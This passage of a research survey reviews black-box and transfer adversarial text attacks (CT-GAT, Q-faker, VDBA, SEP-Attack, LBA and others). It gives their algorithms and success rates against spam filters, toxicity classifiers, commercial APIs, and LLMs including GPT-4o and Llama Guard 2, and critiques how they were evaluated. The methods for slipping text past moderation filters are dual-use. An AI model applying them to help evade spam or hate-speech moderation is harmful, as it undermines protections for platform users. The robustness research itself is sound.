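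To attack a new text, the attacker samples rewritten versions and sends them to the victim until the victim's label changes. The attacker uses the victim's answers only to decide when to stop, not to choose the next version. The attacker needs no data for the victim's task, but someone had to run the earlier attacks that produced CT-GAT's training examples. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) puts the number of these adversarial examples at 1.5 million.

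Lv and colleagues tested CT-GAT on Advbench, a benchmark of security tasks such as spam filtering, with BERT as the victim. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column shows the best result from the other attacks they ran, which included TextFooler, BERT-Attack and ROCKET, an attack that inserts many repeated words or letters.

| Task | Dataset | CT-GAT | CT-GAT trained on word swaps only | Best other attack |
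|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | 10.0% | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Misinformation | SATNews | 39.0% | 1.5% | 30.6% |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | 56.2% | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| Disinformation | CGFake | 99.2% | 69.3% | 97.2% |
| Toxic text | Founta | 99.3% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| Toxic text | Jigsaw | 75.2% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | 14.8% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Spam | Enron | 4.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
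| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 88.0% | 53.0% | 90.3% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | 86.8% | 42.0% | 92.4% |

CT-GAT had the highest success rate on seven of the ten datasets. Its average ranged from 6 to 93 queries per text, compared with 110 to 5,102 for BERT-Attack. CT-GAT still gets many more tries than a pure transfer attack does.

Much of the attack's success comes from changes to characters. When Lv and colleagues trained the generator on word swaps alone, success fell by 35 points on EDENCE and by 45 on FAS. Misspellings and foreign letters break a word into unfamiliar pieces for any model that reads word pieces, so they probably work across tasks.

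Lv and colleagues also trained a second generator to turn altered texts back into originals, and used it to clean texts before they reached the victim model. On CGFake, this cut the success rate of DeepWordBug, a typo attack, from 41.7 to 1.25 percent, but that of BERT-Attack, which swaps words, only from 94.6 to 92.75 percent. The published tests of this defence do not include attacks by CT-GAT.

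### How much carried over from other tasks

The CT-GAT paper's central claim is that adversarial patterns learned on one task help on others. In the most direct test, the word-swap version was trained on three sets of examples of increasing size, then used to attack three classifiers of online posts and comments.

| Source of the training examples | Jigsaw | Founta | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hate-speech dataset | 62.0% | 93.7% | 85.5% |
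| Three hate-speech datasets | 70.5% | 94.8% | 46.8% |
| Those plus three sentiment datasets | 73.8% | 95.8% | 52.0% |

Only the step from the second row to the third adds examples from another task. It raised success by 3.3, 1.0 and 5.2 points, but it also added data, which might have helped whatever the task. On the tweet classifier, attacks succeeded most often with the smallest training set, by a margin of more than 30 points. Lv and colleagues conclude that mixing tasks tends to help, which is fair for the last step but does not explain why success on tweets fell with larger training sets.

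They also investigated why patterns would carry over. For each sentence, they found the 20% of words that mattered most to a classifier, then compared the lists from different classifiers by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Random lists scored 0.125. Classifiers trained on different datasets scored between 0.27 and 0.52, and BERT scored 0.51 with both RoBERTa and XLNet, so different models depend on some of the same words. RoBERTa and XLNet scored exactly 1.0 with each other, which is surprising for two separately trained models.

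The generator has only partly learned which words are most important. Of the words that the word-swap version replaced, 36 percent were among the most important fifth, compared with about 20 percent for random choice. TextFooler finds these words by querying the victim model, and the generator makes up for its less accurate choices with repeated tries.

Five human readers also checked 40 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, FAS and Founta. They judged that the altered text kept its original label 96.5 percent of the time on FAS and 83.5 percent of the time on Founta. If the Founta figure holds for all the successful attacks on that dataset, the success rate there falls from 99.3 percent to about 83 percent.

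### Writing the second half again

Na and colleagues designed Q-faker to send the victim model nothing until the final text. It still uses a substitute model, but trains it on a different dataset for the same task. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on the SpamAssassin emails, it trains the substitute on the Enron emails. The attacker still needs labelled data, but not the victim's.

The substitute is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with one extra layer that turns its internal state into a label. Only that layer is trained, which means adjusting about a thousand numbers. The same GPT-2 also writes the attack text. It keeps the first half of the original and writes a new second half, one token at a time:

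1. GPT-2 reads the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its stored internal values for the text are $h$.
2. The substitute's loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its prediction is from the correct label. The attack moves $h$ in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this ten times:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \frac{\nabla_h \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\|}$$

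3. GPT-2 computes the probabilities again from the shifted values, and the attack combines them with the unshifted ones:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{original}}^{\,1-\lambda} \cdot p_{\text{shifted}}^{\,\lambda}$$

4. It draws the next token from $p_{\text{new}}$ and returns to step 1.

This gets round the gap between words and vectors. The shifted values $\tilde h$ do not have to correspond to any word, because GPT-2 still turns them into a choice among real tokens. The exponent $\lambda$ sets the balance between fluency and attack. Suppose GPT-2 originally gives "today" a probability of 0.6 and "perhaps" 0.1, and after the shift they have 0.2 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.5$, "today" still leads, by 0.35 to 0.22 before rescaling. At 0.97, the value that Na and colleagues used, "perhaps" leads by 0.48 to 0.21. (These probabilities are invented.)

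### Ten queries are too few for the older attacks

Q-faker sends one text per original, while Na and colleagues allowed every other attack, including CT-GAT, ten queries. The table shows results on the four datasets for spam and sensitive information, with BERT as the victim. The second column repeats the figures from the CT-GAT paper, which did not impose this limit.

| Dataset | CT-GAT, original paper | CT-GAT, ten queries | TextFooler, ten queries | Q-faker, one try |
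|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 14.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Enron | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| EDENCE | 88.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 54.6% |
| FAS | 86.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% |

TextFooler's zeros are weak evidence of how good its swaps are. Texts in EDENCE average 22 words, so ranking the words takes about 23 queries, and with a limit of ten the attack stops before its first swap. The spam emails average more than 300 words.

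CT-GAT's drop in success rate is harder to explain by the ten-query limit alone. In the original paper, it averaged 19 queries per text on EDENCE. If each query had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 5 percent, and ten queries would succeed on roughly 40 percent of texts. Na and colleagues got 4.1 percent, so their version of the generator probably differed in some other way, such as how randomly it picked words.

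A fairer comparison is to run each attack without limit on the attacker's own model and then test the resulting texts on another model. Na and colleagues did this with BERT as the attacker's model and a convolutional network trained on different data as the victim. Q-faker kept its GPT-2 substitute instead of using BERT.

| Attack | Amazon-LB | HSOL | SpamAssassin | FAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.4% | 37.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
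| BERT-Attack | 4.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% | 33.8% |
| CT-GAT | 4.2% | 43.2% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| Q-faker | 6.4% | 49.4% | 23.5% | 64.6% |

Q-faker still matches or beats the other attacks on every dataset. BERT-Attack does much better here than it did with ten queries, and it matches Q-faker on HSOL, a hate-speech dataset.

### What rewriting half a text does to its label

TextFooler and BERT-Attack swap individual words, whereas Q-faker replaces half the text, so its success rates are not comparable with theirs. On an automatic measure of similarity to the original text (higher is closer), Q-faker scored 0.55 on CGFake and 0.57 on Jigsaw, while BERT-Attack scored 0.79 and 0.83. When Na and colleagues kept less than half of the original, success rose and similarity dropped sharply.

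When $\lambda$ is 0, GPT-2 finishes the sentence with no adversarial signal from the substitute. Na and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ on Jigsaw improved the attack's success only slightly. This suggests that much of the effect comes from replacing half the text, whatever the replacement, and less from what the substitute learned.

In hate speech detection, Q-faker's rewriting could change a text's true label. HSOL texts average 14 words, so Q-faker rewrites about seven. If a post's only slur is in its second half, the new ending will often leave it out, and a classifier that then labels the post harmless is correct. Na and colleagues also tested Q-faker's texts on four language models that had not been trained for the task. On HSOL, the attack succeeded 42.5 percent of the time against LLaMA-7B, 43.9 percent against Mistral-7B, 42.8 percent against Gemma2-9B and 8.8 percent against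 DeepSeek-7B. A change in the true label would produce nearly equal rates on three separately trained models, but shared weaknesses could produce them too.

Four human readers labelled 50 originals and their altered versions from each of two datasets. Their accuracy fell only from 84 to 82 percent on FAS and from 97 to 94 percent on the other dataset, and they rated how well the meaning survived at 3.8 out of 5 on both. This is good evidence that most of the rewritten texts keep their label. But the paper's text names the second dataset as HSOL, while its table names SpamAssassin. If the table is right, the readers saw no hate speech, and half of what they judged came from a dataset where the attack succeeded only 5.1 percent of the time. The pairs were also chosen at random, so many of the altered texts may have failed to fool the victim, whereas rewrites that remove the offending content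 would be concentrated among those that succeeded.

### Clusters in place of labels

Other attacks start from real texts without labels. One of these, TDOA, which Wang and colleagues used on Google's translator, trains its substitute on cluster labels. The victim's answers influence the clusters, but the substitute never has to reproduce those answers.

*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea, called CEMA, to attack systems that do several tasks at once, such as classifying, translating and summarising the same text. The attacker trains substitute classifiers with as few as 100 queries, alters each text with several attack methods, and sends the version that best fools the substitutes. The researchers report successful attacks on Baidu's and Google's translators, ChatGPT-4o and the image generator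 Stable Diffusion.

VDBA, a 2025 attack with the same first author as CEMA, Wenqiang Wang, removes the queries as well. The attacker has only the texts they want to alter, with no labels from a person or from the victim. The attack has five steps:

1. A pretrained model turns each text into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups.
3. The attacker trains substitutes to predict which group a text belongs to.
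4. The attacker splits the groups again and trains further substitutes on the finer divisions. The purpose is to reduce the damage when a single substitute is wrong near a boundary.
5. Five existing attack methods alter each text to fool the substitutes, and the attacker keeps the candidate that best combines a successful attack with similarity to the original.

In an invented example, an attacker has 400 unlabelled posts. Clustering puts 220 mostly cheerful posts in group A and 180 mostly gloomy ones in group B, and the substitute learns to separate the two groups without mood labels. Swaps that push a post from A towards B may well change the victim's label from "joy" to "sadness" if the victim sorts posts by emotion, but may have no effect if it sorts them by topic.

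The main tests used SST5, which contains film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and Emotion, which contains short posts labelled by feeling. VDBA also attacked language models that classified the same kinds of text, and its highest success rate against any of them was 45.99 percent.

| VDBA's target or setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| SST5, two tests | 52.08% and 45.03% |
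| Emotion, two tests | 43.15% and 42.05% |
| Attacker has only five texts | 27 to 45% |
| GPT-4o, two tests | 35.37% and 27.65% |
| Victim with 28 labels | 85.68% |
| Victim trained for another task | 19.37% |

### How much of VDBA's success comes from the clusters

The baselines for the main tests were attacks that query the victim, each limited to 35 queries per text. That is more than Q-faker's ten, but TextFooler averaged 166 queries on short film reviews when it had no limit, and an attack that stops after a fifth of its usual search will look weak. The comparison is realistic for a service that blocks customers after a few dozen similar requests, but it does not show that the substitutes learned anything useful about the victim.

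The five-text results give reason to doubt this. Splitting five texts into two groups leaves at most two in the smaller group, which is very little data for learning a boundary. Yet the success rate in that setting reached 45 percent, higher than both main results on Emotion. The pretrained model that supplies the vectors may provide most of the useful information, since it already places similar texts close together. Alternatively, the swaps may account for most of the success regardless of the substitute's output.

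A control with random synonyms would separate these explanations. The researcher would replace the same number of words in each text with random near-synonyms, under the same similarity limits, and send the result to the victim once. If random swaps changed the label on 35 percent of SST5 texts, VDBA's substitutes would account for 10 to 17 points of its success; if they changed it on 5 percent, the substitutes would account for nearly all of it. Comparing VDBA with attacks that ran out of queries does not distinguish these cases, so without the control the success rates cannot be credited to the clusters.

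Random changes can also make classifiers err. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace randomly chosen words, it fooled BERT on about a fifth of the short reviews that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler still used queries to choose the synonyms, so the attack was stronger than a truly random control. However, the task had only two labels, so the attack had only one wrong label to aim for.

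The number of labels matters because it sets the minimum probability of the top label, which is 0.5 with two labels but about 0.04 with 28. When another label has a similar probability, a small change to the text can change the prediction. Finely divided labels also make predictions easier to change. On SST5, changing one word can move a review from "negative" to "very negative", which counts as a successful attack although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

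This is the most likely reason VDBA's success rate ranges from 19.37 to 85.68 percent across victims. The attacker cannot find out how the victim divides its labels without queries, so they cannot tell in advance which end of the range to expect. A success rate of 45 percent on a five-step scale is also a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a spam filter, which has two labels and a wide gap between them.

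VDBA includes a theorem in favour of using many substitutes, which amounts to saying that the best of a larger set of candidates is at least as good as the best of a smaller set. This is true even of random candidates, and it helps the attacker only if they can tell which candidate is best. If the substitutes carry no information about the victim, an attacker who makes ten versions and sends only the one they rank highest does no better than one who makes a single version. The gain from more substitutes therefore depends on how well they predict the victim's errors, which the theorem does not address.

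### Training text written by language models

None of these attacks trains its substitute on text that a modern language model wrote for the purpose. CT-GAT and Q-faker use language models to write the attack itself, and the clustering attacks start from texts that the attacker already has. An attacker could instead ask a chat model for a thousand film reviews or customer complaints in the victim's format. The attacker could then query the victim for labels, or have the chat model supply them and send the victim no queries.

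A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a substitute on text written by a language model and compared how well attacks transferred with and without that text. This gap is not surprising, because Liu and colleagues still described transfer attacks on text as underexplored in 2026, with only a few studies.

The closest evidence comes from work on copying models. Dai and colleagues' copies of an IMDB classifier agreed with it most when the queries came from its own training texts, less when they were reviews from another source, and least when they were random Wikipedia sentences. Generated reviews would probably work better than Wikipedia sentences because they are about the right subject. It is harder to guess whether they would work as well as real reviews, because a model asked for a negative review tends to write a plainly negative one, which reveals little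 about where the classifier's decision boundary lies. Papernot and colleagues had designed their synthetic images to explore the region around that boundary.

Better agreement with the victim would not establish better transfer either, because copies with nearly equal accuracy have differed by more than 30 points in transfer. A useful experiment would keep the victim, the attack and the substitute's architecture fixed and change only the training set. The sets would be generated texts labelled by the victim, the same texts labelled by the language model, real texts from a related source, and random words, with equal numbers of texts in each. The difference in transfer between the first two sets would show how much querying the victim helps, as the control in the translation study did for Google. Each attack would get one try per text, and random synonym swaps would show how many of the victim's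 labels change without any substitute.

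## 2025–2026: Several substitutes, a few tries, and language models as targets

The attacks that avoided labelled data left it unclear how much their substitutes contributed. SEP-Attack, which Liu and colleagues presented in April 2026, is more conventional. The attacker uses four ordinary classifiers for the victim's task to build altered texts, then sends the victim the ten most promising. The attack fooled BERT on 99.1 percent of IMDB film reviews and also worked on Google's sentiment service and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model.

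### How SEP-Attack works

The experiments use five classifiers: BERT, its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. One is the victim and the other four are the substitutes.

An ordinary ensemble gives every member equal weight. Unequal weights might suit a particular victim better, but an attacker who sends no queries cannot learn which ones. Liu and colleagues therefore generate many random sets of weights, choose four that differ from one another, and build texts with each. They choose with a determinantal point process, a technique that recommendation systems use to avoid offering near-duplicates. If each row of a matrix $W$ is one set of weights and $K = WW^{\mathsf T}$, the probability of choosing a group $E$ of rows is

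$$P(E) = \frac{\det(K_E)}{\det(K)}$$

where $K_E$ keeps only the entries of $K$ for the chosen rows. In an invented case with two substitutes, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are nearly the same, and their determinant is 0.01. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) it is 0.64, so the method prefers the second pair. (With more rows than substitutes, the denominator as printed is zero. It is the same for every group, so an attacker can still rank groups by the numerator.)

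For a given set of weights $w$, the attack scores a text $X$ with correct label $y$ by how firmly the substitutes hold to that label:

$$\delta(X) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \left( M_n(X, y) - \max_{y' \neq y} M_n(X, y') \right)$$

$M_n(X, y)$ is the probability that substitute $n$ gives the correct label. If a substitute gives 0.70 to the correct label and 0.20 to the next most likely one, it contributes 0.50 times its weight. Its contribution turns negative once it makes an error, so the attacker wants $\delta$ to be as low as possible. For each set of weights, the attack repeats three steps ten times:

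1. Delete each word in turn and compute $\delta$. Then draw a random order for the words, in which those that mattered more tend to come earlier.
2. Go through the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in that order. Replace each with the synonym that gives the lowest $\delta$, and stop when about 20 percent of the words in the text have changed.
3. Restore the original word whose return leaves $\delta$ lowest. Continue until less than 15 percent of the words are different.

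In a 40-word text, the attack would change eight words and then restore three. It measures the importance of words by deleting them, the same crude method that Liu and colleagues criticise in TextFooler. To compensate, they make too many changes at first, then judge each one within the altered text and undo the least useful. The paper does not define its measure of distance from the original, but the limits of 0.20 and 0.15 appear to be shares of words.

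The four sets of weights and ten rounds give up to 40 candidates. To rank them, the attack swaps a few of each candidate's changed words for their closest synonyms and averages $\delta$ over the resulting variants with equal weights. A text that still fools the substitutes after these swaps is more likely to fool another model than one that works only in its exact wording, which probably exploits a quirk of the substitutes. The attacker sends the ten best candidates to the victim.

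### Results on ordinary classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested 500 texts from each dataset. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, and its second column gives the number of queries each attack could make per text. BBA uses the victim model's probabilities, while LeapAttack and HQA-Attack need only hard labels.

| Attack | Queries allowed | Short film reviews | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
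| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |
| HAWR word rules | 10 | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| TextFooler on several substitutes | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| BBA | 100 | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 63.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |

SEP-Attack succeeded at least as often against the LSTM as against BERT on every dataset, and at least as often against the convolutional network on all but Yelp and IMDB. So although two of the four substitutes are closely related to BERT, which should help the attacker, that similarity is not the main reason the attack transfers.

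A longer text is harder to attack with a limited number of queries but easier to attack by transfer. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so a hundred queries are not enough for TextFooler even to rank them. SEP-Attack runs its search on its own models, and a longer text gives it more words to change. It may change up to 15 percent of the words, or 32 in a 215-word review, whereas Jin and colleagues' TextFooler, with no query limit, changed only about 13 words on average to fool BERT. The 99.1 percent is therefore partly due to SEP-Attack's generous limit.

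Defences reduced SEP-Attack's success rate more on short texts than on long ones. Against a BERT also trained on HotFlip's adversarial examples, the attack succeeded 33.3 percent of the time on the short texts of AG News and 85.4 percent on the longer ones of IMDB. Against a BERT protected by SHIELD, an existing defence for text classifiers, it succeeded 47.1 percent of the time on AG News and 97.9 percent on IMDB.

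### What ten tries mean

SEP-Attack queries the victim up to ten times per original text, since it succeeds if any one of the ten versions fools the victim. The victim's answers show which version succeeded but do not guide the search. The attack suits a spammer, who can send ten versions of a message and needs only one to get through, better than someone who would lose an account after the first blocked post.

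The paper does not report how often the top-ranked text works alone. If the ten tries were independent, a success rate of 8.5 percent per try would give 58.8 percent on AG News. The tries are probably not independent, so the real single-try rate is likely higher. HAWR and the TextFooler ensemble also had ten tries, which makes the comparison with them fairer.

The results also do not include a transfer rate as Gu and colleagues define it, because SEP-Attack never checks whether a candidate fools its substitutes. It sends the highest-ranked texts, even if the substitutes still classify them correctly.

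### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. These are their published success rates against BERT:

| Version | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen weights | 57.3% | 89.7% |
| No ranking of candidates | 58.4% | 92.7% |
| Full attack | 58.8% | 99.1% |

The Yelp figure for the full attack is almost certainly a mistake. The main results give 93.0 percent for Yelp and 99.1 percent for IMDB, and two other tables also give 93.0 percent for Yelp at the same settings. The text mentions three datasets but the table has only two, so the researchers may have merged two rows.

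With the corrected figure, the varied weights add 1.5 points on AG News and 3.3 on Yelp. Ranking adds 0.4 and 0.3 points, which is one or two texts out of 500. One reason may be that the number of variants used for ranking is only 2 percent of the text's word count, rounded up, so a 40-word news story gets one. But Liu and colleagues tried eight settings, up to 30 percent of the words, and success stayed between 58.2 and 58.8 percent on AG News and between 92.7 and 93.0 percent on Yelp.

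The amount of over-editing mattered more. Raising the temporary limit from 17.5 to 20 percent of the words increased success from 50.2 to 58.8 percent on AG News and from 86.7 to 93.0 percent on Yelp. Raising it further to 22.5 percent added about a point and took longer. No test left out over-editing, and none gave the rival attacks the same synonym lists. SEP-Attack leads HAWR by 36 points on AG News and 50 on Yelp, and most of that lead comes from parts of the method that nobody has tested separately.

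### What the substitutes were trained on

The paper does not name the substitutes' training data. It reports all five classifiers' accuracy on each dataset, and it uses BERT, the LSTM and the convolutional network in turn as the victim. The researchers therefore probably trained every model on the same public training sets. The attacker would then have the victim's own training data, as in the 63-model study by Yuan et al.

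Accuracy on short film reviews is also surprisingly high, at 96.7 percent for BERT and 94.6 percent for the convolutional network. Jin and colleagues' BERT scored 86.0 percent on the same collection. With 500 test texts, a gap of almost 11 points is too large to be due to chance. One possible cause is that some test reviews were also in the training data, in which case the attack may have worked partly on texts the models had memorised.

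The commercial services are a better test because the researchers could not have deliberately used the same training data. They tested 100 Yelp reviews, with ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and the convolutional network as substitutes.

| Attack | Queries allowed | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| HAWR word rules | 10 | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| BBA | 100 | 30.9% | 58.7% |
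| LeapAttack | 100 | 29.9% | 59.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 37.1% | 55.4% |

SEP-Attack's lead on Google is large, with about 73 successes out of 97 against 36 for the best rival. On Alibaba it beat LeapAttack by about four reviews, which could be chance, although it used a tenth as many queries. If the substitutes were trained on other Yelp reviews, the attacker still had an advantage, because the test texts came from the same source.

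### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

Liu and colleagues did not ask human readers to check SEP-Attack's texts, and some of their published examples are doubtful. In a news story about jobs, "employers" became "employing" and "organisation" became "organisms". In a film review, "good performances" became "adequate performances", which weakens the praise the classifier was supposed to detect.

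Evidence from other attacks suggests this is a serious problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), built a benchmark from five standard language tasks and 14 ways of altering text. According to their abstract, around 90 percent of the machine-made examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The detailed results do not support that claim, because people saw only a minority of the examples.

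Wang and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models as substitutes. They discarded examples that fooled one substitute but not the other two, and examples with more than 15 percent of the words changed. They kept a remaining example only if at least four of five people gave it the original label. The table shows what happened to the examples, averaged over five word-level attacks.

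| Task | Did not fool the other substitutes | Too many words changed | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Inference (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Question and answer sentence (QNLI) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
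| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

About 90 percent of the examples failed, most because they did not transfer or had too many changes. Human readers rejected 53 to 71 percent of the examples they saw. Some of the rejected examples were ambiguous rather than wrong, since two dissenting readers were enough to reject one.

This rejection rate may matter especially for transfer attacks, because a filter that keeps only texts that fool several models will also keep texts whose correct label has changed. The same would apply to SEP-Attack, which looks for texts that lower the confidence of four models at once.

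The remaining examples were still effective. ELECTRA, a pretrained model that Wang and colleagues had not used to build any of them, scored 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE, although AdvGLUE also includes examples that people wrote by hand.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-swap attacks. Readers gave the correct label to 88.8 percent of the originals and 71.9 percent of the altered texts. They also identified 60.3 percent of the altered texts as computer-altered.

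| Attack | Altered reviews that readers labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, use a language model to find words that would fit in a gap. A word can fit a sentence and still mean the opposite of the one it replaces. In contrast, TextFooler's altered reviews were not significantly harder for readers to label than the originals. The share of invalid examples therefore depends heavily on where an attack gets its synonyms, so applying one study's figure to another attack is risky.

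*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the lowest figure, for an attack that both replaces and removes words. Evaluators judged that 7 percent of its examples kept the original meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. Nearly all the examples targeted a RoBERTa model trained to resist such attacks, which probably forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

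People also find this task hard. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by swapping words. They succeeded about half the time and needed an average of 10.9 queries, close to SEP-Attack's ten. Other readers judged that only 58 percent of the successful texts kept their original sentiment.

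### A few hundred queries and no substitute

An attacker who can make more queries may not need a substitute. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the victim's hard labels and is designed to use few queries. It first swaps random words for synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can. It then repeatedly picks one of the changed words and proposes a different synonym.

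LBA saves queries by deciding whether each proposed text is worth sending. It favours changes at positions that have often flipped the label before, and texts that are fluent and close to the original. The decision is partly random, so the search occasionally accepts a less promising text instead of getting stuck near its starting point. LBA can also change the same word again later, whereas many earlier attacks choose a final replacement for one word before moving to the next.

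The table shows LBA's results against BERT at its smallest query budgets, next to SEP-Attack's. The two studies used different copies of BERT, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Dataset | LBA's queries | LBA's success rate | Words LBA changed, on average | SEP-Attack's success rate, ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 58.8% |
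| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 93.0% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 99.1% |

SEP-Attack needs far fewer queries than LBA but also needs four trained classifiers. On IMDB, LBA changed about nine words per review on average, while SEP-Attack could change up to 32, so LBA's changes are probably harder to notice.

The comparison also shows how much the edit limit affects a success rate. With 100 queries on AG News, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack both reached 78.0 percent in Guo and colleagues' tests, but only 30.4 and 33.0 percent in Liu and colleagues' tests. Guo and colleagues set no limit on the number of changed words, and the two attacks changed about a third of the words in each text. Liu and colleagues' 15 percent limit would explain most of the difference if it applied to every attack, but they do not state that they applied it to the rival attacks.

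Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts from each of two datasets. The volunteers gave LBA's texts the original label 90.6 percent of the time on IMDB but only 70.4 percent on short film reviews. Changing three words in a 20-word review can easily change the opinion it expresses.

### Word swaps against language models

Companies increasingly use general language models as classifiers by giving them written instructions instead of training them on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues tested SEP-Attack on three such models, again with ten tries per text. The accuracy columns show how often each model was right before the attack.

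| Victim | Accuracy, AG News | Success, AG News | Accuracy, Yelp | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |

HAWR did not exceed 23 percent on any of them. SEP-Attack was 17 to 29 points less successful here than against BERT, as one would expect when the victim was not trained on the substitutes' training data. Its success on Yelp is still high for models that are much better at English than an LSTM. Altered labels may account for part of that success.

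Guo and colleagues' quality check can be used to separate the two effects, although they did not design it for that. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, label the texts that LBA had built to fool BERT. They used its answers in place of human judgement, but the answers also show how well the texts transferred to GPT-4o in a single try.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on original texts | GPT-4o's accuracy on texts that fooled BERT |
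|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% |

On three of the four datasets, texts that fooled BERT every time lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than four points. Accuracy fell more on short film reviews, but human readers also gave those texts the original label only about 70 percent of the time, so GPT-4o was probably right to change many of its answers. However, LBA builds its texts for one victim and does nothing to help them transfer, so an ensemble attack might do better.

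Attacking language models directly works much better than this. With 50 to 200 queries per text, LBA's starting procedure fooled a small version of GPT-4o on 71.7 percent of short film reviews and 50.7 percent of Yelp reviews. Even after LBA reduced the changes, about a fifth of the words were different, so many of these texts may also have lost their meaning.

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. This older method has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, without analysing why the victim chose its label. It succeeded at most 1.2 percent of the time across five datasets covering spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. VDBA reported success on 28 to 35 percent of texts against GPT-4o, and the difference may be partly due to the tasks. A spam message with one synonym swapped is still obviously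 spam, but a small edit can easily move a text between two neighbouring shades of sentiment.

Sultana and colleagues' own attack uses several language models to analyze the victim's decision and rewrite the text, with up to eight rounds of feedback. It fooled GPT-4o on 47 to 97 percent of texts, depending on the dataset. Of the texts that fooled GPT-4o, 68 to 100 percent also fooled smaller, separately trained classifiers.

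That transfer was from a strong model to weaker ones, the direction that also worked better between BERT and LSTMs, so it doesn't show that texts built to fool small classifiers will also fool large ones. Many of the texts had also changed in substance. The researchers found that rewritten hate speech was less aggressive, that spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that some fake news contained invented scenarios.

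*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tests transfer in the opposite direction, from small models to a large one. The researchers built adversarial examples on BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers and sent them to Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta. They counted only texts that Llama Guard 2 had classified correctly before the change. Transfer was 8 to 15 percent on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and 1.8 to 3.1 percent on the Jigsaw comments.

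Llama Guard recognised only about 6.5 percent of Jigsaw's toxic comments before any attack, because its categories leave out ordinary rudeness. This left few correct answers to overturn, so the Jigsaw figures do not show that it resists attack. On the toxic half of ToxiGen, the part that matters to someone evading a filter, transfer rose to between 31 and 42 percent. The paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture, but it tested only one victim and substitutes from two closely related families, which is too little evidence for that conclusion.

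Among chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, some inputs found on open models also affect closed ones, but researchers disagree about how reliably this happens.

### How well older models stand in for newer ones

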